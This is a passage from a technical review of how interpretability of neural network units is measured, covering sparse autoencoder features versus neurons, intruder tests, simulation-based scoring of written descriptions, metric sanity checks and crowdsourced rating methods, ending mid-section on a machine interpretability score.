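Superposition works only if each feature is rarely active. Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reasoned that one might therefore recover the features by looking for a set of directions that can rebuild each activation using only a few of them at a time. Without this sparsity requirement, there would be no unique solution, because infinitely many combinations of 4,096 directions produce the same 512-number activation.

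Bricken and colleagues first tried to get neurons that each respond to one thing by training language models in which few neurons are active at a time, but the neurons still responded to several things. They explain why with a simple example, in which four equally common contexts are each followed by a different token and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only in the first context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Minimising the loss therefore favours a neuron that responds to two contexts. Training an autoencoder on squared error doesn't create this particular incentive.

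People can still misinterpret sparse autoencoder features. Suppose that dogs produce the activations (1, 0) and that poodles, which are also dogs, produce (1, 1). Representing a poodle with a "dog" feature and a "poodle" feature incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ, while using a single direction along (1, 1) incurs about 1.41λ. Training may then leave the "dog" feature inactive for poodles, and anyone who explains it as "dogs" will wrongly predict that it activates for them. Researchers call this absorption, and it results from the same sparsity penalty that separated cats from cars.

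### Ratings of features and neurons

One of Bricken and colleagues' features responds to Arabic script. This script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature misses some Arabic script, such as a common prefix that activates a different feature. Bricken and colleagues say they picked this example because it was easy to analyse.

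To judge typical features, one of the researchers rated a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from across each unit's whole activation range, since the strongest examples alone can hide a unit's other meanings. Bricken and colleagues divided the range into 11 equal intervals. The rater formed an interpretation of the unit and then gave points for:

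- his confidence in it (up to 3);
- how well the activating tokens fitted it (up to 5);
- how well it matched the tokens that the unit makes the model more likely to predict (up to 3, with a possible extra point if any mismatches were weak);
- how specific it was (up to 3).

One rater scored 412 activation intervals from 162 neurons and features, each out of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature interval got 12. Intervals with stronger activation fitted the interpretations better.

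A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but all the ratings came from one member of the team. He wasn't told which units were features, but he may have recognised them by how rarely they were active. He also rated his own interpretations instead of making predictions that could turn out wrong. In a separate test, a language model was given a written explanation of a unit and had to predict whether the unit makes a particular token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

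The comparison also left out 460 of the 4,096 features. These 460 were either never active or active on fewer than one token in a million. The never-active features don't affect the network's behaviour. But Bricken and colleagues found almost none of the extremely rare ones interpretable, so including the rare ones would have lowered the features' scores.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a version of work that Templeton and colleagues published in 2024, reports a similar comparison for a much larger language model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In a manual inspection of 50 random features and 50 random neurons, the neurons seemed much harder to interpret and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The features also did better than the neurons when a language model made predictions for 100 of each.

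The 2024 vision study *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* found that people recognised a common pattern more easily in the images for learned directions in convolutional networks than in those for neurons. Colin and colleagues also conclude from the study that superposition affects some models more than others, so a benchmark that tests only neurons can hide real differences between models. Their later study of six vision transformers did not test neurons.

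### The Monosemanticity Score

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score for how closely a unit's activating images resemble each other. A separate image model measures the similarity sₙₘ of every pair of images. The unit's activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, determine how much each pair counts:

MS = Σãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σãₙãₘ, over all pairs n ≠ m

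Suppose two parrot photographs have rescaled activations of 1 and a similarity of 0.9, and a photograph of a ruler has an activation of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.1 to each. The pairs have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is 0.5. Without the ruler it would be 0.9. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of by their total weight. A unit active on few images would then always score near zero, yet the paper reports scores of up to 1.00, so the weighted average that its text describes is presumably what Pach and colleagues computed.)

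Pach and colleagues checked the score with 71 online workers. Each question showed the 16 most strongly activating images for each of two units, and the worker picked the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each of 1,000 questions, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from about 56% when the two scores were less than 0.1 apart to over 90% when they were more than 0.8 apart. The researchers deliberately included many pairs with large gaps. Agreement would probably be lower for randomly drawn pairs, because most features score well below the best ones.

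This experiment supports the score as a measure of visual similarity. It doesn't directly show that people understand features better than neurons, because Pach and colleagues mixed both kinds of unit in the questions and reported only how often people agreed with the score.

Features score much higher than neurons. In the last layer of CLIP, neurons averaged 0.0135, while an equal number of features averaged 0.12 or 0.16, depending on the type of autoencoder. But neurons averaged 0.0135 in all five layers that Pach and colleagues tested, with almost no variation between neurons. This is probably because most images activate a neuron moderately, and rescaling turns that activation into a substantial weight. The score then comes close to the average similarity of random images, whatever the neuron's top images show. Features avoid this because they are inactive for most images. Being inactive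 for unrelated images is an advantage in an explanation, but the people in the study saw only the top 16 images, so any difference they noticed could be much smaller than the difference in scores.

### Finding the intruder

The intruder test comes from research on topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. In 2009, Chang and colleagues showed people the words of one such group with an outsider added. The outsider is easy to find when the group makes sense, as in "goal, referee, league, butter, striker", but people can only guess when it doesn't.

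In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted the test to features from four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model. Each trial has four short texts that activate a feature and one intruder that activates a different feature instead. The activating tokens are highlighted, as are random tokens in the intruder so that it doesn't stand out. Random guessing would identify the intruder 20% of the time. All four activating texts in a trial come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, and the feature's score is the average over all ten levels.

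Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features. They found the intruder in 65% of trials, and in 78% when the examples came from the highest levels. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it on about 56% of trials and guessed correctly on a fifth of the other 44%, which adds the remaining nine points. With the same knowledge, they would have scored 78% on a two-option test. That is close to the 80% in the forced-choice study of nine vision models, although the materials are too different for a direct comparison.

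Language models ranked the features in much the same order as people did. The rank correlation between the human scores and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.85, though the human scores were mostly higher. In a smaller test of 40 features, the correlation between two human judges was 0.87. The smallest language model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave an average score of only 27%, so a feature's score depends a lot on the judge. A method that used a small model to compare whole texts had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores, perhaps because it gave little weight to the highlighted tokens.

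Scores for single features are imprecise because most features had only 10 to 20 human trials. With 15 trials, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. The judges were also the researchers who designed the test. More importantly, Paulo and Belrose tested only features, so their results don't compare features with neurons.

### What an intruder can and cannot reveal

Most methods for scoring features require someone to write an explanation first, so a low score may mean that the feature is confusing or that the explanation is bad. The intruder test removes this ambiguity. It also allows for features that people can recognise but can't easily put into words. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if someone can intuitively tell which examples activate it.

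However, a judge who finds the intruder learns only that the other four texts have something in common. If all four mention Tuesday in a sentence about a meeting, the feature might respond to Tuesdays, to weekdays or to meetings. An intruder about gardening would be equally easy to spot in each case. A text about a Wednesday appointment that does not activate the feature would be a much better test, because it would separate these explanations. The intruder test also cannot detect absorption, because texts that should activate the feature but don't never appear among its activating examples.

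Because all four examples come from one activation level, the test can miss changes in a feature's meaning between levels. If a feature responded strongly to cats and weakly to cars, the examples would all be about cats at the highest levels and cars at the lowest, and a judge could score well at every level. Paulo and Belrose partly addressed this with a second test, in which all five texts activated the feature but one came from a different level. Llama 3.1 70B found a text from the lowest level among four from the highest in 51% of trials, so the examples often changed noticeably with activation strength. This could mean that some features have several meanings, or one meaning that comes in degrees. When the four texts from the same level came from low levels, Llama did no better than chance, and it did worse when the odd one came from a high level.

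### Proteins, where lay readers cannot judge

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied the intruder test to a model that predicts the 3D shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a feature responds to certain positions in the chain. Someone without training in biology could not say which stretch of amino acids is out of place, so the paper used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Claude found the intruder at least half the time for 17 of 141 features.

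Jedryszek and Crook tested the judge on 20 control features that each detect one kind of amino acid. It scored 17% when they limited its answers to 16 tokens, and 97% when they raised the limit to 512. Without these controls, they could have mistaken the effect of a short answer limit for a lack of meaning in the features.

The judge relied mostly on which amino acids were highlighted. A rule that compared only these amino acids found the intruder in 36.3% of all trials, slightly more than the judge's 34.3%, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with the judge also passed with the rule. Responding consistently to one amino acid is a real pattern, but biologists would learn more from features that respond to an amino acid's role, such as binding zinc. To test for such features, Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same amino acids. No human experts judged the features, so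 it is unknown whether they would have used the surrounding context more.

### Unstable features and misleading labels

If features are real parts of a network, a second autoencoder with a different random starting point should find them again. Jedryszek and Crook compared three autoencoders trained on the same layer and found that 17 of the 141 features had reasonably close counterparts in the other two. Nine of these 17 passed the intruder test, compared with eight of the 124 less stable features. However, four features that respond to zinc-binding positions were unstable even though independent biological records confirmed what they detect, so a benchmark that excluded unstable features would lose these too.

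The features that Bricken and colleagues picked by hand were much more stable. When the researchers trained a second language model from a different random start, the activations of its matching Arabic feature correlated at 0.91 with those of the original. Hand-picked features are probably easier to find again than most.

A clear pattern in a feature does not prove that the network learned it. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model, an autoencoder still found many features for single tokens, such as the word "nature". In an intruder test, any judge could pick out the example that didn't match such a feature. Bricken and colleagues could not make much sense of the other features, and concluded that training creates richer structure. But Lamsiyah and colleagues cite later experiments in which features from trained and randomised models had similar average scores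 on common interpretability measures in several settings.

A feature's label can also mislead people. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the main Claude 3 Sonnet experiments with public autoencoders for the language model Llama 3.1. They could extract features and use them to change the model's outputs, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. They also struggled to tell features with similar themes apart. The feature in their title activates on coffins, which someone reading the label "coffee" would not expect. In an intruder test, a text about coffins would count as an activating example, so a judge who picked it as the intruder would be marked wrong. But if such texts are rare, they will hardly affect the score.

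An accurate description of what activates a feature may be little help in predicting its effects. Guo, Li and Chen studied a language model completing a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey (*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, 2026). They ranked features by how strongly their activations were statistically linked to the model's answers. Switching off the top feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but across four pairs of models and autoencoders, predictions based on such links were usually wrong even about the direction of the effect.

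In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked directly at which tokens a feature makes a model more likely to produce. Only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a clear group of related tokens. But they set each of their three thresholds at the median of one layer, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. Some of the remaining features may control where the model gets information rather than which word comes next.

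Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies and concluded that researchers need separate evidence for four claims: that an autoencoder recovers the intended structure, that people can interpret its features, that the network uses those features, and that they are useful for a task. A single setting can prevent an autoencoder from recovering the right structure. In an artificial test with 128 known features, one autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. The true features of a real network are unknown, so coherent examples can't show that an autoencoder has found them.

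### Features as the units of a benchmark

The evidence justifies including learned features in a benchmark and no longer treating a low score on neurons as proof that a layer can't be understood, but it is too weak to justify dropping neurons altogether. All the comparisons favour learned features, but those done by people on language models rely on one rater and an informal inspection, and the large tests with other people mostly left neurons out.

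A network's neurons are fixed once training ends, but its features depend on the autoencoder's size, sparsity and random initialisation. A good score therefore depends on both the network and the autoencoder. Researchers comparing models have to train their autoencoders in the same way, and those comparing explanations should use the same published autoencoder.

Clearer features can also capture less of a layer's activity. Pach and colleagues found that features were clearer when only one could be active per image, but the reconstruction then captured 31% of the variation in the layer's activations, compared with 75% when 50 could be active. Bricken and colleagues measured how much of a layer's contribution to the model's predictions remained when they replaced its activations with the reconstruction. The result was 79% with 4,096 features and 94.5% with 131,072. A benchmark should report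 how much the features capture alongside the human score.

A convincing comparison would draw neurons and features at random from the same layer, including rare features, and show both to the same people without saying which is which. The examples would come from the whole activation range, and the wrong answer options would closely resemble the right ones. Adding features from a randomised copy of the network would show how much of the score comes from patterns that exist without training the network.

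## How should a written description of a unit be scored?

The intruder test works without a written description, but researchers often need one because a large model has too many features for anyone to look through examples of each. With descriptions, they can search thousands of features for a word like "deception", but inaccurate descriptions will mislead them. Researchers usually measure a description's accuracy by testing whether someone who has only the description can predict the unit's activations.

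### Predicting activations from words

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had a language model do both the describing and the predicting. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to study the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. The procedure has three steps for each neuron:

1. GPT-4 reads texts that activate the neuron, along with the activation for every token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
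2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It receives the description and some texts without their activations, and predicts the activation for every token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If aᵢ is the real activation on token i and sᵢ the predicted one, with averages ā and s̄, the score is

ρ = Σᵢ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σᵢ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

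The autointerpretability score is 1 if the simulator's predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Doubling every prediction would leave the score unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. Bills and colleagues also paid contractors to write descriptions, which scored better than GPT-4's but still poorly, so better writing alone would probably not have solved the problem.

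Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions. They also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them. The method worked worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

A low score may be due to the neuron, the description or the simulator. Paulo and Belrose designed their intruder test to avoid this ambiguity. High scores also have problems.

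### Errors behind the high scores

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. The observational test treats a description as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept, and on no others. For example, the description "years between 2000 and 2003" is wrong about a text that mentions 2001 if the neuron is inactive, and wrong about a text that mentions 1999 if the neuron activates. The intervention test treats the description as the causal claim that the model uses this neuron to represent the concept. If so, changing the neuron's activation should change how the model handles the concept.

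Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the expected kind. "All and only" is a demanding standard, and a description that fails it may still be a useful approximation. The interventions are also a strict test for individual neurons, because if a network spreads a concept over many neurons, changing one of them may do almost nothing, however accurate its description. Huang and colleagues end by questioning whether neurons are the right thing to describe and whether ordinary language is a good way to describe them.

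### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, developed two tests that need less, in which a language model only has to answer yes or no. In detection, the model reads a description and several texts and decides which texts activate the unit. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes fuzzing as a test in which the model decides whether the highlighted tokens in each text are the ones that activate the unit. The highlighting is correct in some texts and wrong in others.

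The two tests catch different mistakes. Suppose a unit activates on the word "stop" in texts about traffic. The description "texts about traffic" would do well in detection but badly in fuzzing, because it gives no reason to expect activation on "stop" rather than "road". *Open Source Automated Interpretability*, a post by the developers, presents both tests as an inexpensive first pass over a model's features, followed by slower methods where needed.

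According to a blog post by EleutherAI, simulation scoring is too lenient towards broad descriptions. The post gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "stop after don't" is too narrow, and "the word stop" is too broad, but a simulator that predicts activation on every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation.

The score of a wrong description depends on the test texts. Suppose a neuron activates on "stop" only after "don't", but its description says it activates on every "stop". If a text has 20 tokens, including one "stop" after "don't" and one in "bus stop", a simulator that predicts equal activation on both gets a correlation of 0.69. If the text has 200 tokens and ten uses of "stop", still with only one after "don't", the correlation falls to 0.31. The description is equally bad in both cases, but the longer text contains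 more counterexamples. Bills and colleagues' main test contained few counterexamples because half of its texts strongly activated the neuron.

### What raters miss when they see only the top images

Studies of vision models have often asked people an even easier question, whether a description fits the images that activate a unit most strongly. Bau and colleagues checked their concept labels this way. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this measures only recall, the share of a unit's activating inputs that the description covers. Raters never see images that fit the description but don't activate the unit.

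Suppose a unit activates on 100 of 10,000 images, always equally strongly, and all 100 show golden retrievers. The description "animal" is true of 4,000 images, including those 100. Raters will agree that each of the 100 shows an animal, so recall is 1. But anyone who relied on the description would also expect activation on 3,900 other images, and would be wrong every time. Precision, the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit, is only 100/4,000 = 0.025. For a unit that is either on or off, the correlation is

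ρ = (P(both) − P(unit)·P(concept)) / √( P(unit)(1 − P(unit)) · P(concept)(1 − P(concept)) )

= (0.01 − 0.01 × 0.4) / √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.12

When the unit and the concept are both rare, this is close to √(precision × recall), so low precision or low recall lowers the score.

Repeating the calculation for other descriptions of this unit shows how much the choice of score matters. Suppose 400 of the images show dogs of any breed and 50 of the golden retrievers are puppies.

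| Description | Recall | Precision | Forced choice | Correlation, top and random images | Correlation, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Golden retriever puppy | 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.25 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.025 | 80% | 0.65 | 0.12 |

The forced-choice column shows how often a person who believed the description would pick the activating image from a pair. The other image in the pair is a random inactive one, and the person is assumed to guess when the description does not distinguish the two. The next column imitates Bills and colleagues' sampling, with 25 of the unit's top images and 25 random images that do not activate the unit.

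A person who believes that the unit responds to dogs in general would get 98% of the forced-choice trials right. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng classify the forced-choice test of Zimmermann and colleagues as close to one of the scores that cannot reliably detect overly broad explanations. A high interpretability score therefore shows that people can tell activating images from very different ones, but not that they can tell them from similar images that don't activate the unit.

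Scoring two descriptions on only a sample of top and random images can reverse their ranking. Over all 10,000 images, "golden retriever puppy" scores 0.71 and "animal" scores 0.12, but on the sample "animal" scores higher (0.65 against 0.58).

### Two sanity checks

To study this problem, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng first put 19 earlier evaluation methods into a common framework. Each method uses a metric to compare two lists, one of a unit's activations on a set of inputs and one of how strongly each input shows the described concept. Human raters, an existing labelled dataset or a language model can supply the second list. With this framework, researchers can test the metric separately from the rest of the method, even for methods as different as simulation and crowdsourced ratings.

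The team proposed two tests that start from a correct description. The missing labels test removes a random half of the concept's labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, to imitate a description that is too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score after either change. A metric passed a test if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. The team ran both tests on real units from vision and language models and on idealised units that matched a concept perfectly.

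The table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

| Metric | Labels missing | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| AUC (close to forced choice) | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
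| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |

AUC is the probability that an activating input fits the description better than an inactive one. The mean activation difference is a unit's average activation on inputs that show the concept minus its average on the rest. The F1-score combines precision and recall, and IoU is the measure of overlap from *Network Dissection*. Another metric that passed was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at different levels of recall. The team tested 18 metrics.

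Most failures happen because units are usually inactive. The description "dog" in the example is wrong about 300 images, but those are only 3% of the 9,900 on which the unit is inactive, so AUC hardly falls. Accuracy is even less informative, because a description that fitted none of the 10,000 images would be right about 99% of them. When units activated on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test. Sparse autoencoder features are designed to be rarely active, so a poor metric does the most harm when it is used to score their descriptions.

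This weakens some of the evidence that features are easier to describe than neurons. Bricken and colleagues, and the later work on Claude 3 Sonnet, scored descriptions by rank correlation on top and random inputs, a method that failed both tests. The bias applies to both neurons and features, so features may still be easier to describe, but how much easier is uncertain.

Random labels are an artificial kind of error, but the results were essentially the same when the team used real broader categories in place of the random extra labels. The team also argues that many familiar mistakes amount to describing a unit too broadly or too narrowly. A description that covers only one meaning of a polysemantic unit is too narrow, while "birds" is too broad for a unit that responds to flying birds.

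The team also tested the metrics on units whose correct description they knew, such as class outputs. They scored every pairing of unit and description and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. Correlation achieved 0.88, where 1 is perfect, and recall 0.67. Correlation's result fell to 0.66 when it was computed only on top and random inputs. Cosine similarity came second with 0.87, but it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. Passing the sanity checks is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good metric.

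Metrics that fail the sanity checks remain in use. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose a label for a vision unit, generate five images of it, and measure how strongly they activate the unit. The language model uses the results to propose a better label, and this repeats for ten rounds. For one unit, the process replaced "pool table" with "weightlifting". The final labels had an average AUC of 0.95 on generated images. But if a unit responds to both golden retrievers and huskies, images generated from the label "golden retriever" won't reveal its response to huskies. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng found that scores based on generated inputs favour narrow descriptions for this reason. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that AUC fails the sanity checks, and also report a correlation over real images. It averaged only about 0.05, though this was higher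 than for the three other methods they tested.

### Asking people about the whole range of images

Measuring correlation with human ratings is expensive because people have to judge whether each image shows the concept. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that testing a single description on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. The paper presents two ways to reduce the number of ratings.

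Choosing the images at random would not work with a small sample. If a concept appears in 1% of images, a random sample of 90 will contain none of them about 40% of the time, and the correlation is then impossible to estimate. The team instead used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and corrects for this afterwards. An image is informative if it activates the unit strongly and shows the concept. Since nobody knows in advance which images show the concept, SigLIP provides a rough guess. The probability of choosing image x is approximately

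q(x) ∝ |ā(x) · c̄(x)|

where ā(x) is the unit's activation and c̄(x) is SigLIP's estimate of the concept's presence, both measured in standard deviations from their average. If the program is 20 times as likely to choose an image as it would be under random sampling, that image counts only one twentieth as much in the final estimate. With this method, the team needed about 30 times fewer images for the same accuracy.

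The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a revised version of the study, shows that the benefit of importance sampling depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. For concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, importance sampling reduced the average error of the estimate from 68% to 9%. For concepts that SigLIP could barely recognise, the error was 27%, the same as with random sampling.

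### Why rating errors matter

To test how reliable the raters were, the team had nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge each of 300 images for five units with clear concepts, such as "lizard". The workers disagreed with ImageNet's labels 13% of the time.

Rater error can greatly lower the score when a concept is rare. Suppose a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, and a single rater with a 13% error rate judges each one. The rater will correctly mark 87 of the 100 images but wrongly mark 1,287 of the other 9,900, so only about 6% of the marked images show the concept. Even a perfect description of a unit would have a correlation of only about 0.21. A majority vote of three independent raters would raise this to about 0.39.

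The second improvement was to combine the ratings using Bayes' rule, which takes into account how likely the concept was before anyone rated the image. Let π be this prior probability and η the error rate. If k of m raters say that the concept is present, the probability that it really is present is

P = π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [ π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ ]

Two yes ratings raise the probability to only 31% if the prior is 1%, but to 98% with a prior of 50% from SigLIP. Using SigLIP's estimates as priors, the team reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as many ratings.

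The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently and equally often on every image, but a confusing picture may mislead all of them. The team later tried a model in which some images were harder than others, but it gave slightly worse results. The 13% may also be too low for units whose concepts are less clear than "lizard".

With 90 images and two raters per image, testing one description cost $0.72. The study tested five description methods on 100 random units in each of two models, for a total of 1,000 descriptions and $720. The team estimated that the same accuracy would otherwise have cost $108,000, 150 times as much. The 2026 version used 180 images and three raters per image, which raised the cost to about $2.16 per description. Although this tripled the number of ratings, the team expected errors of about 20% to 25% of the true correlation, up from its earlier estimate of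 12% to 16%. The original $720 was therefore probably too low for the accuracy the team wanted.

### Which methods gave the best descriptions?

The two models were ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and all the units came from late layers. Raters saw a description and 15 images at a time and selected the images that showed the concept. The five methods produce descriptions in different ways:

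- Linear Explanations finds the concepts that best predict a unit's activations over their whole range, using SigLIP's judgements of which images show which concepts.
- CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match a unit with an entry from a list of concepts.
- INVERT chooses the dataset label, or the broader category, with the highest AUC.
- MAIA is a language model agent that can inspect a unit's top images, generate new ones and edit existing ones.
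- Describe-and-Dissect has language models describe and summarise the top images.

The table shows correlations averaged across both models. In the columns for human ratings, every image had the same prior probability of showing the concept.

| Method | Human ratings, 2025 | Human ratings, 2026 | Human ratings and SigLIP priors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
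| CLIP-Dissect | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| MAIA | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| INVERT | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Linear Explanations ranked first and CLIP-Dissect second in every column, while the order of the other three methods changed. The methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones, although they can write much more detailed descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods focus on the top images, which makes their descriptions too narrow, and that the quality of their descriptions varies more from unit to unit. Raters who saw only top images could not have noticed that the descriptions were too narrow.

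The lead of Linear Explanations over CLIP-Dissect is less certain than the team's conclusions imply. With human ratings alone, the difference in the 2026 study was not statistically significant for ResNet-50 (p = .06) or for the transformer (p = .43). It became significant for both models only when the team added SigLIP's priors. But Linear Explanations learned its descriptions from a SigLIP model, so adding these priors may favour it. On the transformer, they increased its lead from less than 0.01 to almost 0.09. Its advantage over the other three methods was significant even without SigLIP.

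Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. CLIP-Dissect's descriptions of late ResNet-50 units had an average correlation of 0.19 in an automated test by Oikarinen and colleagues, but only 0.03 in a similar test by Zaigrajew and colleagues. CLIP-Dissect scored higher than Describe-and-Dissect in the first test but lower in the second. These results don't show how closely such automated tests agree with human judgement.

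All the correlations are low. Rating errors explain only part of this, because the team's automated scores were low too. Another reason is that one concept is often not enough to describe a unit. When the researchers let Linear Explanations combine several concepts with different weights, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", its automated score on ResNet-50 rose from 0.24 to 0.38. These descriptions averaged 4.7 concepts. They predict activations better, but they would be harder for a person to remember and apply, and they cost more to test because raters have to judge every concept separately.

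### What activates a unit and what the unit does

Apart from Huang and colleagues' interventions, every score described so far concerns the inputs that activate a unit, not the unit's effects on the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The description "activates on full stops" would be equally accurate in both cases.

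In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature's input and output sides differ. They built an agent, a language model that can run its own experiments, to investigate 250 sparse autoencoder features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, the agent wrote one description of the inputs that activate the feature and another of the words that become more likely when the feature's activation is increased.

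To test an input description, a language model writes some texts that should activate the feature and some closely related ones that should not. The description passes if at least 80% of the texts in each group behave as predicted. This guards against both errors in the "stop" example. If the description is too broad, some texts that fit it will not activate the feature, and if it is too narrow, some texts just outside it will. However, the test can easily miss an unrelated second meaning. If a feature responds to cats and car bonnets and the description is "cats", the model may write texts about cats and dogs but none about cars.

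The output description gets another score, which rises when the description covers words that the feature makes more likely and falls when it includes words that the feature makes less likely. The agent could revise its descriptions up to ten times after seeing their scores, which makes the pass marks easier to reach than in a single attempt on fresh evidence.

Both descriptions passed for 215 features. Liu and colleagues then compared the two descriptions of each feature and found that they differed in meaning for 70.7%:

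- For 63.7% of the features, the meanings differed but were related. One feature activates on words about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai.
- For about 7%, there was no clear connection. One feature activates on "progress" and related words and promotes British English forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".
- For the remaining 29.3%, the meanings were the same. One feature activates on construction materials and promotes words such as "mortar" and "limestone".

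The 70.7% depends heavily on where one draws the line between related and identical meanings. The researchers counted construction materials and "limestone" as the same concept, but legal citations and "statutes" as different ones. They made these judgements with a language model's help and reviewed them themselves. Two researchers separately and independently rated 40 sampled features, but they judged how well the agent had explained the connection, not which of the three groups each feature belonged to.

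Because a language model's task is to predict what comes next, we should also expect a difference between what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. For example, a feature might sensibly activate on "eligible" and promote "apply". A person who knew only the input description would probably not predict "apply" with any confidence, but someone who wanted to change the model's behaviour would need to know about it. In a test on 500 pairs of concepts and features, Liu and colleagues used both descriptions to select features suitable for steering the model's output, which improved the steering results by 23% over using all the features. A benchmark should therefore score the two descriptions separately, because a method can be right about what activates a unit and wrong about its effects.

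## Can a machine replace the human judge?

Language models already score written descriptions of units, because people could not check hundreds of thousands of descriptions. Researchers who explain vision units with images have the same problem, since human tests are too slow and expensive to cover whole networks or guide their training. Zimmermann and colleagues expected automatic measures built on their human data to help produce more interpretable models.

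In *Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). A program takes the forced-choice test, and its score is meant to predict how well people would do on it.

### A program that takes the forced-choice test

The program receives the same 18 reference images and two query images as a participant. It compares them using DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. DreamSim combines several vision networks, which its developers adjusted to match human judgements. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers and measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

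Let f(q, e) be the similarity between a query image q and a reference image e, and let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images. For each query image, the program calculates how much more it resembles E⁺ than E⁻:

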